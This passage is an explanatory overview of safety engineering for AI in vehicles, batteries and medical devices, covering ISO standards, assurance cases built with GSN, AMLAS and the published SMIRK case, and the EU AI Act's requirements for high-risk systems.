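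They rate this event S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so ISO 26262 requires only quality management (QM). The test in ISO 21448 leaves out exposure. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, the team must assess the residual risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a QM rating does not justify skipping this analysis. Their argument is convincing here because the driver who is supposed to correct the car's mistake may not know it has made one.

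ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI itself. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* says that it defines the properties and risk factors behind both poor performance and malfunctions of AI in vehicles. Developers use it alongside the two older standards, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the three fit together. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and every part that is not an AI model, even a conventional image filter inside an AI system. ISO 21448 applies when a function relies on complex sensors such as cameras. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models in it.

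The AI safety life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 starts with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements. The team then specifies, collects and checks the data, tracing every safety requirement to a data requirement and back. It builds the model and tests it, first separately and then as part of the larger system. If the AI cannot meet a requirement, perhaps because the data has too few pictures of snow, the engineers return to the vehicle's design. They can restrict the feature to dry weather or add a second kind of sensor. Monitoring continues after release, and a modified AI system needs new approval before it goes back on the road.

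### From a vehicle requirement to a number

Abbaspour and colleagues work through the derivation of AI safety requirements for the motorway detector. They begin with a requirement on the vehicle, that it must use diverse kinds of sensing to confirm that it is where the feature may operate. They then refine it from several directions:

| Starting point | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% of accuracy when GPS is up to 5 metres off, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad |
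| Reliability | Classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation |
| Fairness | Keep differences in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads, within 2% |
| Safety analysis | Calculate a confidence score at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, alert the driver and start slowing down within 0.1 seconds |
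| Known weaknesses | Check the sensors every ten minutes; if the estimated position drifts more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h |
| Measures outside the car | Update the map at least every 24 hours |

The two reliability limits are far apart. At five classifications a second, a detector makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors where the other limit allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an overall target. At 100 km/h, the stricter limit allows one false classification per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting the target requires that no more than one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. Testing the detector alone cannot show whether that is realistic, because it depends on the roads and the drivers.

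If tests in realistic scenarios show too high a risk, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The original procedure for the 24 AI hazards did not link test limits to the probability of harm. Abbaspour and colleagues offer their numbers as a proof of concept and do not test a detector against them. One requirement creates a new hazard, because a car that slows to 10 km/h on a motorway is likely to be hit from behind.

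Two technical reports that ISO's committee on AI in vehicles started in June 2026 may also help with such numbers. One applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, and the other is titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

### The battery case

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, combined ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

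Skoglund and colleagues place a simple conventional monitor beside the network. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to the worst kind of overheating. Engineers can develop it under ISO 26262, and the network can still provide better estimates in normal operation. But the network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can catch every dangerous way the network can fail. In this design, the network itself must still avoid some failures, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies to those.

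They then tested how faulty inputs affect an existing network's estimates. A computer stores each voltage, current or temperature reading as 64 bits, each either 0 or 1. The researchers fixed one bit at a time, first at 0 and then at 1, for 62 of the bits in each input. For each of the resulting 372 faults, they compared the network's estimates with those it made from clean data.

Some of the faults stayed hidden for much of the battery's discharge. The network receives its readings on a scale from 0 to 1. If the eleventh bit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.8 is unaffected because that bit is already 1, but a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6. The voltage reading falls as the battery empties, so this fault had a significant effect only below about 44% charge, and a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it. With the twelfth bit stuck at 1, faults in the current reading mattered most above about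 73% charge, and those in the temperature reading mattered most below about 33%.

Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors and faults in the temperature the smallest. Yet bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than they distorted the other two inputs. Engineers therefore cannot rank these faults from the corrupted data alone and have to run the network.

A simple range check would catch the reading of 1.6, since the scale ends at 1. A bit stuck at 0 can be harder to notice. If the tenth bit is stuck, 0.8 becomes 0.05, which is still within the scale.

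The experiment is good evidence that this network needs protection, but it does not show that the monitor protects the network, because Skoglund and colleagues leave the monitor's evaluation to future work. If the monitor reads the same faulty voltage signal as the network, both could give wrong results. The network was also trained on only six discharge cycles, whereas overcharging happens while the battery charges.

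### Machine learning in medical devices

Medical device makers already had a risk management standard, ISO 14971, which the draft European standard for the AI Act also borrows from. On 17 June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which adds guidance for devices that use machine learning. According to the final draft by ISO (2026), the guidance neither creates a new process nor expands the requirements of ISO 14971. Manufacturers still identify hazards and hazardous situations, control the risks, show that the benefits outweigh the overall residual risk, and collect information once the device is in use.

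The annexes cover the AI hazards. One gives examples of hazards and hazardous situations, and another helps manufacturers identify hazards in their own device. Further annexes cover bias and devices with some autonomy. BSI, the British standards body, lists training data, explainability, cybersecurity, model drift and continuous learning among the other subjects. The final draft recommends that the risk management team include people who know how clinicians work and can judge how useful the device's results are in practice, as well as specialists in machine learning, computing, testing and usability.

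The draft also separates acceptance criteria, which concern the device's performance, from risk acceptability criteria, which concern harm to people. Developers easily confuse the two. Manufacturers should set the acceptance criteria before development so that test results cannot influence them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a program flags possible strokes on brain scans and its maker accepts it if it misses no more than 5% of them. In a hospital with 400 stroke patients a year, it may miss 20. If doctors who read the same scans notice 18 of these, two patients are treated late. If the doctors come to rely on the program and notice only ten, ten are treated late. The program meets its performance criterion in both cases, but it puts five times as many patients at risk in the second. The maker would have to judge how severe the delays are and weigh them against the program's benefits,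 such as faster treatment for the other 380 patients.

The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. ISO 14971 itself still covers a chatbot that counts as a medical device, but the manufacturer has to work out on its own how a confabulated diagnosis could lead to harm.

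## How does a listed hazard become part of an assurance case?

A manufacturer that has followed the standards described so far has a hazard list with a reason beside each entry, a set of limits and test results. It still needs an assurance case to explain why an outsider should believe that the car will brake for a pedestrian. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long written safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now mention safety cases in their safety policies too.

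### Claims, context, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the network misses at most 1% of pedestrians". The context sets the conditions under which the claim should hold, such as daylight and speeds below 70 km/h. Evidence, typically a test report, establishes facts that people can trust. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that links the evidence to the claim.

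Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) find in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that the safety reports published by makers of automated vehicles often only imply their argument. A reader learns that the company drove many test kilometres, but not why that number is enough.

The top claim of an assurance case determines what the rest of the case has to prove. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks when operating within its defined scope. This claim covers performance as well as safety, so a braking system that never brakes would fail it even if the car never hit anyone. They also suggest that a database of common AI hazards would make hazard identification faster and more consistent.

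Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly proposed at the University of York. Its main symbols are these:

- A rectangle is a goal, which means a claim.
- A parallelogram is a strategy, the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones.
- A circle is a solution, a reference to a piece of evidence.
- A box with rounded ends holds context, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications.
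- A small diamond marks a claim or strategy that the writers have not developed yet.

A reader starts at the top and checks what supports each claim. The support is either a set of smaller claims or a circle, which represents evidence. Every branch should end in a circle or a diamond, which marks a claim that still needs support, so readers can see where evidence is missing.

Loba and colleagues separate two kinds of argument that people tend to mix. A risk argument covers how the system keeps each hazard from causing harm, and its evidence might include a low rate of missed pedestrians. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust a step in the risk argument, such as the quality of the test pictures used to measure that rate.

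### One branch from hazard to gap

In this invented example, the makers of the braking car turn one of the 24 listed AI hazards, insufficient data representation, into a branch of their safety case.

| Part of the branch | Content |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | The data contains too few pedestrians of some kinds, so the network may miss them |
| Data requirement | At least 300 separate encounters for every combination of skin tone (3 groups), lighting (4), distance (3) and how much of the person is hidden (3) |
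| Context | Town roads, up to 50 km/h, no snow |
| Claim | In every combination, the network misses at most 1% of pedestrians |
| Evidence for one combination | Dark-skinned, dusk, medium distance, fully visible: 3 misses in 1,000 encounters |
| Gap | Dark-skinned, unlit road, far away, mostly hidden: only 40 encounters, no misses |

The requirement covers 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. The figure of 300 comes from the claim, made with 95% confidence, that the network misses at most 1% of pedestrians. If the network misses a share *p* of pedestrians, the chance that it misses none in 300 independent encounters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so 300 encounters without a miss support the claim. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and the team then has to collect more data.

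For the combination in the evidence row, the observed rate is 0.3% and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.8%, so the claim holds there. In the last row, the network had no misses in 40 encounters, but that only rules out rates above 7.2%. The team therefore records the gap in the case and excludes unlit roads from the context until it has more data or has added an infrared camera.

Even good test results have two weaknesses. With 108 separate tests at 95% confidence, about five combinations would pass by luck if the true rate were exactly 1% everywhere. The confidence limit also accounts only for chance variation. If all the encounters come from one city, the limit doesn't show how the network will perform in another, so the confidence argument has to address that separately.

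### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building such branches is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It sets out six stages that run alongside the development of a machine learning component. At the end of each stage, the team writes an argument by filling in a GSN pattern. If a test fails, the team goes back to earlier stages.

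1. **Scoping.** The team works out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. The artefact is a set of safety requirements for the component, for example that it must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away.
2. **Safety requirements.** Developers translate this into something a test can measure, such as identifying people with an accuracy of at least 93%, whatever their pose. The artefacts are the machine learning safety requirements and a record of the reviews or simulations that checked them.
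3. **Data.** The team writes data requirements under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then produces separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, a log of how it made them, and the results of checking them.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models and choose one. They produce the model, a log that justifies their decisions, and the internal test results.
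5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen. They produce the verification results and a log of how they kept the data apart.
6. **Deployment.** The team puts the model into the system and tests it in realistic scenarios. It produces the integration test results and a log of the erroneous behaviour it expects, so that engineers can design a response.

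Data coverage belongs in the third stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of concealment, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. At 300 encounters per combination, a team would need about 5 million encounters. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot have complete coverage, and they ask the team to identify what is missing and explain why the system is still acceptable.

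The way a model is deployed can make up for some of its weakness. In another of their examples, a detector is right in only 80% of images, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But a pedestrian behind a parked van in one image is usually still behind it a tenth of a second later, so the errors are not independent and the real gain is smaller.

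AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements it receives from the rest of the system are correct. If nobody noticed that hard braking tilts the camera, the component can meet every requirement and the car can still release its brakes too early.

York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers that wider problem. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative, eight-stage method that derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. The stages begin with the operating context and its hazardous scenarios, then cover the design, its possible failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. AMLAS starts from the requirements that SACE allocates to a learned component.

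### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case with its evidence. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022) published the full case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system they developed in a simulator, along with its software and data. They believe it is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers.

When the car's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects anything that does not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The operating conditions are very easy: a straight country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even so, the assurance case needed all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes,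 and the project took two years.

The team tested the detector on 208,884 images that it had kept out of development:

| Requirement | Limit | First network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
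| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first network alone exceeds the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector brings them within the limit but raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard and unnecessary braking as the harder one for a driver to control, so the trade-off is defensible. The percentages are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian. The complete detector found 98% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

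The complete detector missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, but this barely affected the averages because only 1,031 of the pedestrian images, about 0.5%, showed someone partly hidden. The team recorded the weakness in its log of erroneous behaviour. The same detector would have had a worse overall result if the test data had included more hidden pedestrians.

The network was trained on three adult figures and no children, but with the anomaly detector it found 99.4% of a child's appearances within 80 metres. However, the child was a single simulated boy. The simulator let the team vary only gender and age, so the case has no evidence about skin colour.

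Borg and colleagues give no confidence limits, and any simple calculation of them from the number of images would be misleading. The camera recorded ten images a second, and the pedestrian images come from 1,848 scenarios with three figures. That is about 110 nearly identical images per scenario, so the data holds far less information than 200,000 separate encounters would.

In the final tests, the complete system faced 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. The team chose these from 2,430 and 324 possible combinations respectively, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car braked for all 25 pedestrians and none of the shapes, but it still hit two of the pedestrians. It hit one, who ran towards it from 20 metres away, at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. It slowed from 11 metres a second to about 3 before hitting the other.

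Both collisions count as passes, because the safety requirement is that the car starts to brake when a collision is imminent. This is reasonable for a driver aid, since braking cannot always stop a car in time. But a reader who sees only "all tests passed" could easily think that nobody was hit.

### From a list of concerns to measurable goals

AMLAS focuses mainly on models trained on labelled examples before they go into use. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that it stays generic because it does not assume any specific shortcomings of AI. Their *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns* instead starts from the list of AI hazards and works through the goals and requirements described earlier to produce a table that links each concern to a life-cycle stage, a requirement and a method.

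Besides checking labels, as described earlier, the driverless train's developers have to compare how the track detector performs on real and synthetic images. Railway accidents are rare, so they have to train and test the detector partly on synthetic images. One goal is that it performs about equally well on both, measured by the area where the predicted and actual track overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. A detector that is equally bad on both would also meet this goal, so the team needs a separate minimum performance requirement.

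Schnitzer and colleagues consider equal performance insufficient because the result depends heavily on which images the team compares. They add a second goal, that the network processes real and synthetic images in a similar way. To check this, the team records how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to each kind of image and compares the two distributions. If they differ by more than a set amount, the synthetic data is suspect even when performance is equal.

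For robustness, the study lists conditions such as sensor noise, bad light, dirt on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden track. The team simulates them by altering real images, so the robustness evidence can be no stronger than the argument about synthetic data. A table with one concern per row makes that dependence easy to miss. The study also includes a goal of searching for unknown conditions that weaken the detector, since nobody can show that the list is complete.

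Deliberate attacks, by contrast, were judged extremely unlikely in the risk analysis. The requirement for them is a written argument for leaving them out, approved by experts in safety, AI and railways, so how strict it is depends on how strict those experts are.

The *Landscape* and AMLAS complement each other well. AMLAS provides the upper part of the argument tree and the independent verification, while the *Landscape*'s list of concerns gives writers of the assurance case specific claims to put at the bottom. Schnitzer and colleagues left a thorough treatment of their goals in GSN to later work.

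### Prompts for the assessor

Loba and colleagues point out that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, sets criteria for judging a safety case but offers no procedure for constructing the argument. The criteria take the form of long lists of prompts (topics that a sound case should address) and common pitfalls.

The prompts come in four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. A case must address every mandatory prompt. It can omit a required prompt only if the topic cannot apply to the product, so the case for a vehicle without machine learning can omit the prompts on training data. It can omit a highly recommended prompt if its writers give a good reason, and the recommended prompts are optional.

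An assessor reviewing the braking car's safety case might read a prompt about people with an unusual appearance and look for the branch that covers wheelchair users. If there is none, the developer has to add one or justify its absence. The prompts work as a memory aid for someone who did not write the argument and has no stake in it. As with any list, though, an assessor can tick a prompt because the case mentions wheelchair users, without asking whether 40 encounters were enough.

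### Widening the case

AMLAS and SACE concentrate on safety, but an automated car can also treat groups unequally or film people without their consent. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses such problems with a whole-system approach. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case links the social, ethical and technical arguments so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded case relies on established safety practice. The University of York presents BIG as also suitable for autonomous systems that use frontier and general-purpose models.

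For the hiring tool, this would put equal treatment, which a pure safety case would leave out, near the top of the tree. The drawback is a much larger document with conflicts that no test can settle, such as the one between keeping records for an auditor and protecting applicants' privacy.

Lee and colleagues tackle a different problem, that teams use the same words for different kinds of reasoning. Their taxonomy of January 2026 has three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The argument types could look like this for the braking car:

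| Type of argument | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Tests show that the network misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians |
| Comparative | The car hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do |
| Causal or explanatory | The brakes cannot release early, because a second sensor must first confirm that the road is clear |
| Risk-based | The expected number of injuries is below the agreed limit |
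| Normative | The design follows the relevant standards and ethical principles |

The types can overlap, and a real case usually combines several. Distinguishing them helps a reviewer because each type fails in a different way. A comparative argument is worth little if the baseline is poor, and Lee and colleagues note that people often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody certified. They also warn that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change in ways the application's owner can't control. A case written for the earlier model then no longer describes the product, so they want teams to link claims to continuously updated measurements.

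### Looking only for good news

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four common criticisms of assurance cases: there is too little guidance on building a good argument, the cases are prone to confirmation bias, they depend on a healthy regulatory culture, and they deal poorly with uncertainty. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued the point about confirmation bias most forcefully. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so Leveson wants them to try to show that it is unsafe.

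In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

Supporters of safety cases can cite the same review, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases". The accident proves that a safety case can be worthless, but it can't show how often that happens or whether the engineers would have done better without one.

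SMIRK contains a small example of a favourable reading. The requirement for runs of five images allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of runs. The results table in the same paper applies a limit of 3%, so the complete detector passes with 2.3%, although it fails the requirement as written. This may be just an editing slip, but the conclusion of the case is that the detector meets all its requirements.

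### Putting a number on confidence

The confidence limit in the pedestrian branch applies to one test, but a decision-maker wants to know how far to trust the whole tree. Suppose the top claim depends on ten smaller claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, for example because they rely on the same simulator, the chance is 95%. The figure thus depends mainly on how the claims are connected, which nobody has measured.

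Loba and colleagues mention a proposal to use subjective logic, which divides the judgement on each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty and passes these values up the tree. This can distinguish a claim with little evidence, such as the one with 40 encounters, from a claim with evidence against it. However, the values at the bottom often still come from expert judgement, and the calculation does not make them more accurate.

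Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that evidence about a neural network can ever justify the confidence that a critical system requires. Such systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly 3 billion failure-free tests, which no team can run, so engineers rely on a thorough understanding of the design, which they do not have for a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure in the conventional way.

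Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with AMLAS, which collects evidence about the learned component itself. Their approach suits the hydrogen shutdown, because a simple sensor can act as the guard. It suits the braking car less well, because a guard that checks for pedestrians must also recognise them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both approaches, with several different guards so that safety does not depend on a single network.

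### Recording doubts and bringing in reviewers

A common reply to both objections is to put the doubts into the case as defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, or the step that leads to it, might be false. In the pedestrian branch, one defeater could be that annotators misjudged skin tone in dark pictures, which the team can answer by having a second person check a sample. Another could be that the test encounters took place on the same streets as the training pictures, which the team can answer by testing in another city. Any defeater the team does not answer stays in the case, where an assessor can see it.

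Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes this search a central task. Writers look for defeaters throughout and record how they resolved each one. They stop when they can justify believing that no remaining doubt would change the decision, and they list those doubts with the risk each carries. This makes Leveson's advice part of the writing process. Some bias remains, because a team that wants to finish can choose defeaters it knows how to answer.

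Loba and colleagues ask for a separate "soundness argument" that explains how the writers dealt with uncertainty, including through defeaters and independent reviews. They base this on their experience of creating and assessing safety arguments, which is relevant but doesn't show how many faults these methods find.

SMIRK offers some direct evidence that review finds missed requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations each inspected the requirements and the data specification on their own, then compared findings. They added two requirements that the team had missed: the detector must find pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance. The team also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained, on the same principle as the earlier calculation with two analysts.

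These reviewers belonged to the project, so they were less independent than an outside assessor. They formally inspected the requirements and the data specification but not the test results, where the 1% limit had become 3%. Borg and colleagues published the whole case, so anyone can find this discrepancy.

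## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems, and which hazards does it name?

The SMIRK team wrote its assurance case voluntarily. The EU AI Act will soon require the provider of a high-risk system to find the system's hazards, deal with them and document the evidence. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The Act names some AI hazards across several articles, and the provider must find the rest.

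### Two routes into the high-risk class

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's current wording. Article 6 describes two ways a system becomes high-risk.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through its role in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The system must be such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must be required to assess the product. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A camera that keeps lift doors open while someone stands between them would qualify. Software that sends lifts to the busiest floors normally would not, because the Act now excludes systems that serve only efficiency, convenience or similar purposes. But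 the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger someone, for example if the same software could move the lift while its doors are open.

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, evaluating students, deciding on public benefits and prioritising emergency calls. The hiring tool from the earlier examples falls under this route because the list includes systems that analyse and filter job applications.

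A provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk. A tool that only converts CVs into a common file format may qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. A tool that scores job applicants profiles them, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

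The systems discussed so far would probably fall under the Act as follows:

| System | Route | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool; loan-scoring model | Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Power-grid fault detector | Annex III, if it counts as a safety component | From 2 December 2027 |
| Program that flags strokes on brain scans | Medical device, if an outside body must assess it | From 2 August 2028 |
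| AI protective device in a machine | Machinery law | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Braking car; driverless train | Vehicle and rail law | Through later changes to those laws |

The last two rows differ from the others because Annex I, the list of product laws, has two sections. Providers of products in Section A must meet Articles 9 to 15 directly. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, which include cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment. Lawmakers are to add corresponding requirements to each sector's own rules. No equivalent of the Act's provisions on biased data will therefore apply to the car that overlooks dark-skinned pedestrians until lawmakers add one to vehicle law.

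Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose assistant's intended purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

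An employer can also become a provider. If it turns a chatbot that is not high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants, it takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the employer technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this obligation if it had clearly stated that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores such a statement may have to find the chatbot's weaknesses itself.

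### The amendments of July 2026

The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Systems already on the market get more time, often with no deadline. If the provider has lawfully sold even one copy of the hiring tool before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The rule spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to postpone a redesign that would correct a known bias.

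Four other changes affect high-risk systems:

- Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, which leaves eleven product laws in Section A. As mentioned earlier, the Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.
- The Commission can limit individual duties for a Section A product if the product's own law protects people at least as well. It has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, since their makers already follow detailed risk management rules.
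- Small and medium-sized companies, and those that have just outgrown that category, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation.
- The rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) and providers of AI that is not high-risk. The provider of the hiring tool would need this permission to compare ethnic groups, though not to compare men and women, because EU data protection law does not treat a person's sex as specially protected data.

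### Articles 9 to 15 for a hiring tool

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the tool's life. The provider must identify and evaluate known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and add any that emerge once employers use the tool. It must then address these risks in the same order as under the machinery directive, with design changes first and information or training for users last. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

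The Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". This wording does not specify who makes the judgement, and the Act does not define "hazard" or state how much risk is acceptable.

Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. But the step that calls for measures refers only to risks identified for the system's intended use. A provider would still be unwise to ignore misuse, because Article 14 on human oversight explicitly covers it.

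Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data for biases, such as the preference for men in past hiring decisions, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the setting in which the system will be used, so job applications from Sweden may be a poor basis for a tool sold in Portugal.

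Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the tool, in enough detail for an authority to check compliance. Article 12 requires the tool to log events automatically. If women's scores drop after an update, the logs should help the provider find out when and why.

Under Article 13, employers receive instructions for use that cover the tool's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that can lead to harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires a design that lets recruiters understand the tool's limits, override a score and stop the tool. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

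Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names several kinds of attack, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a CV with hidden text that raises its score. Providers of systems that keep learning while in use must also deal with feedback loops. If the hiring tool prefers men and then learns from the people the employer hired, it may become more biased with each round of hiring.

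None of these articles sets a numerical limit for accuracy, bias or any other aspect of performance. The hiring tool doesn't need an outside check before sale, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that can require one. Some deployers must themselves assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that a draft template for this assessment is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

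### How many requirements concern an AI hazard?

In September 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues published a count of the Act's requirements that directly address AI hazards, which they call AI-specific risk sources. Because the Act is continuous prose, they first had to decide what counts as one requirement. They took the smallest numbered units of Articles 8 to 15 and split any that contained separate blocks of text or several verbs such as "shall". Article 9(6), for instance, counts as two requirements because it requires providers to test the system and then sets out what the tests must ensure.

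This produced 111 candidates, from which they removed 24:

- four from Article 8, which only requires compliance with the articles that follow
- seven that permit something without requiring it
- six that concern the Commission, assessment bodies or parts of the Act itself
- seven that only introduce the requirements after them

Anyone who applies the same rules should arrive at the same 87 requirements, which makes this the most solid part of the study.

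Four AI engineers and researchers then independently classified each requirement as addressing an AI-specific risk source, prescribing a process or calling for documentation. They could add a second label, and they rated their confidence in each label as low (0.33), medium (0.66) or high (1.00). The category with the highest total won, and the raters settled ties by discussion. With these weights, one rater with high confidence outvotes three with low confidence, by 1.00 to 0.99. The study does not report how often a minority won.

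| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk source | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
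| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

Article 9 gets a zero because it requires providers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks but does not name any AI hazard. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act leaves this search to providers by design. The zero also partly reflects how they defined the categories, because a duty to identify every foreseeable risk covers all AI hazards without naming any.

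The percentages are a poor measure of how much work or protection each category involves, because the duty to print the provider's contact details and the duty to use representative data each count as one requirement.

### The 40 risk sources

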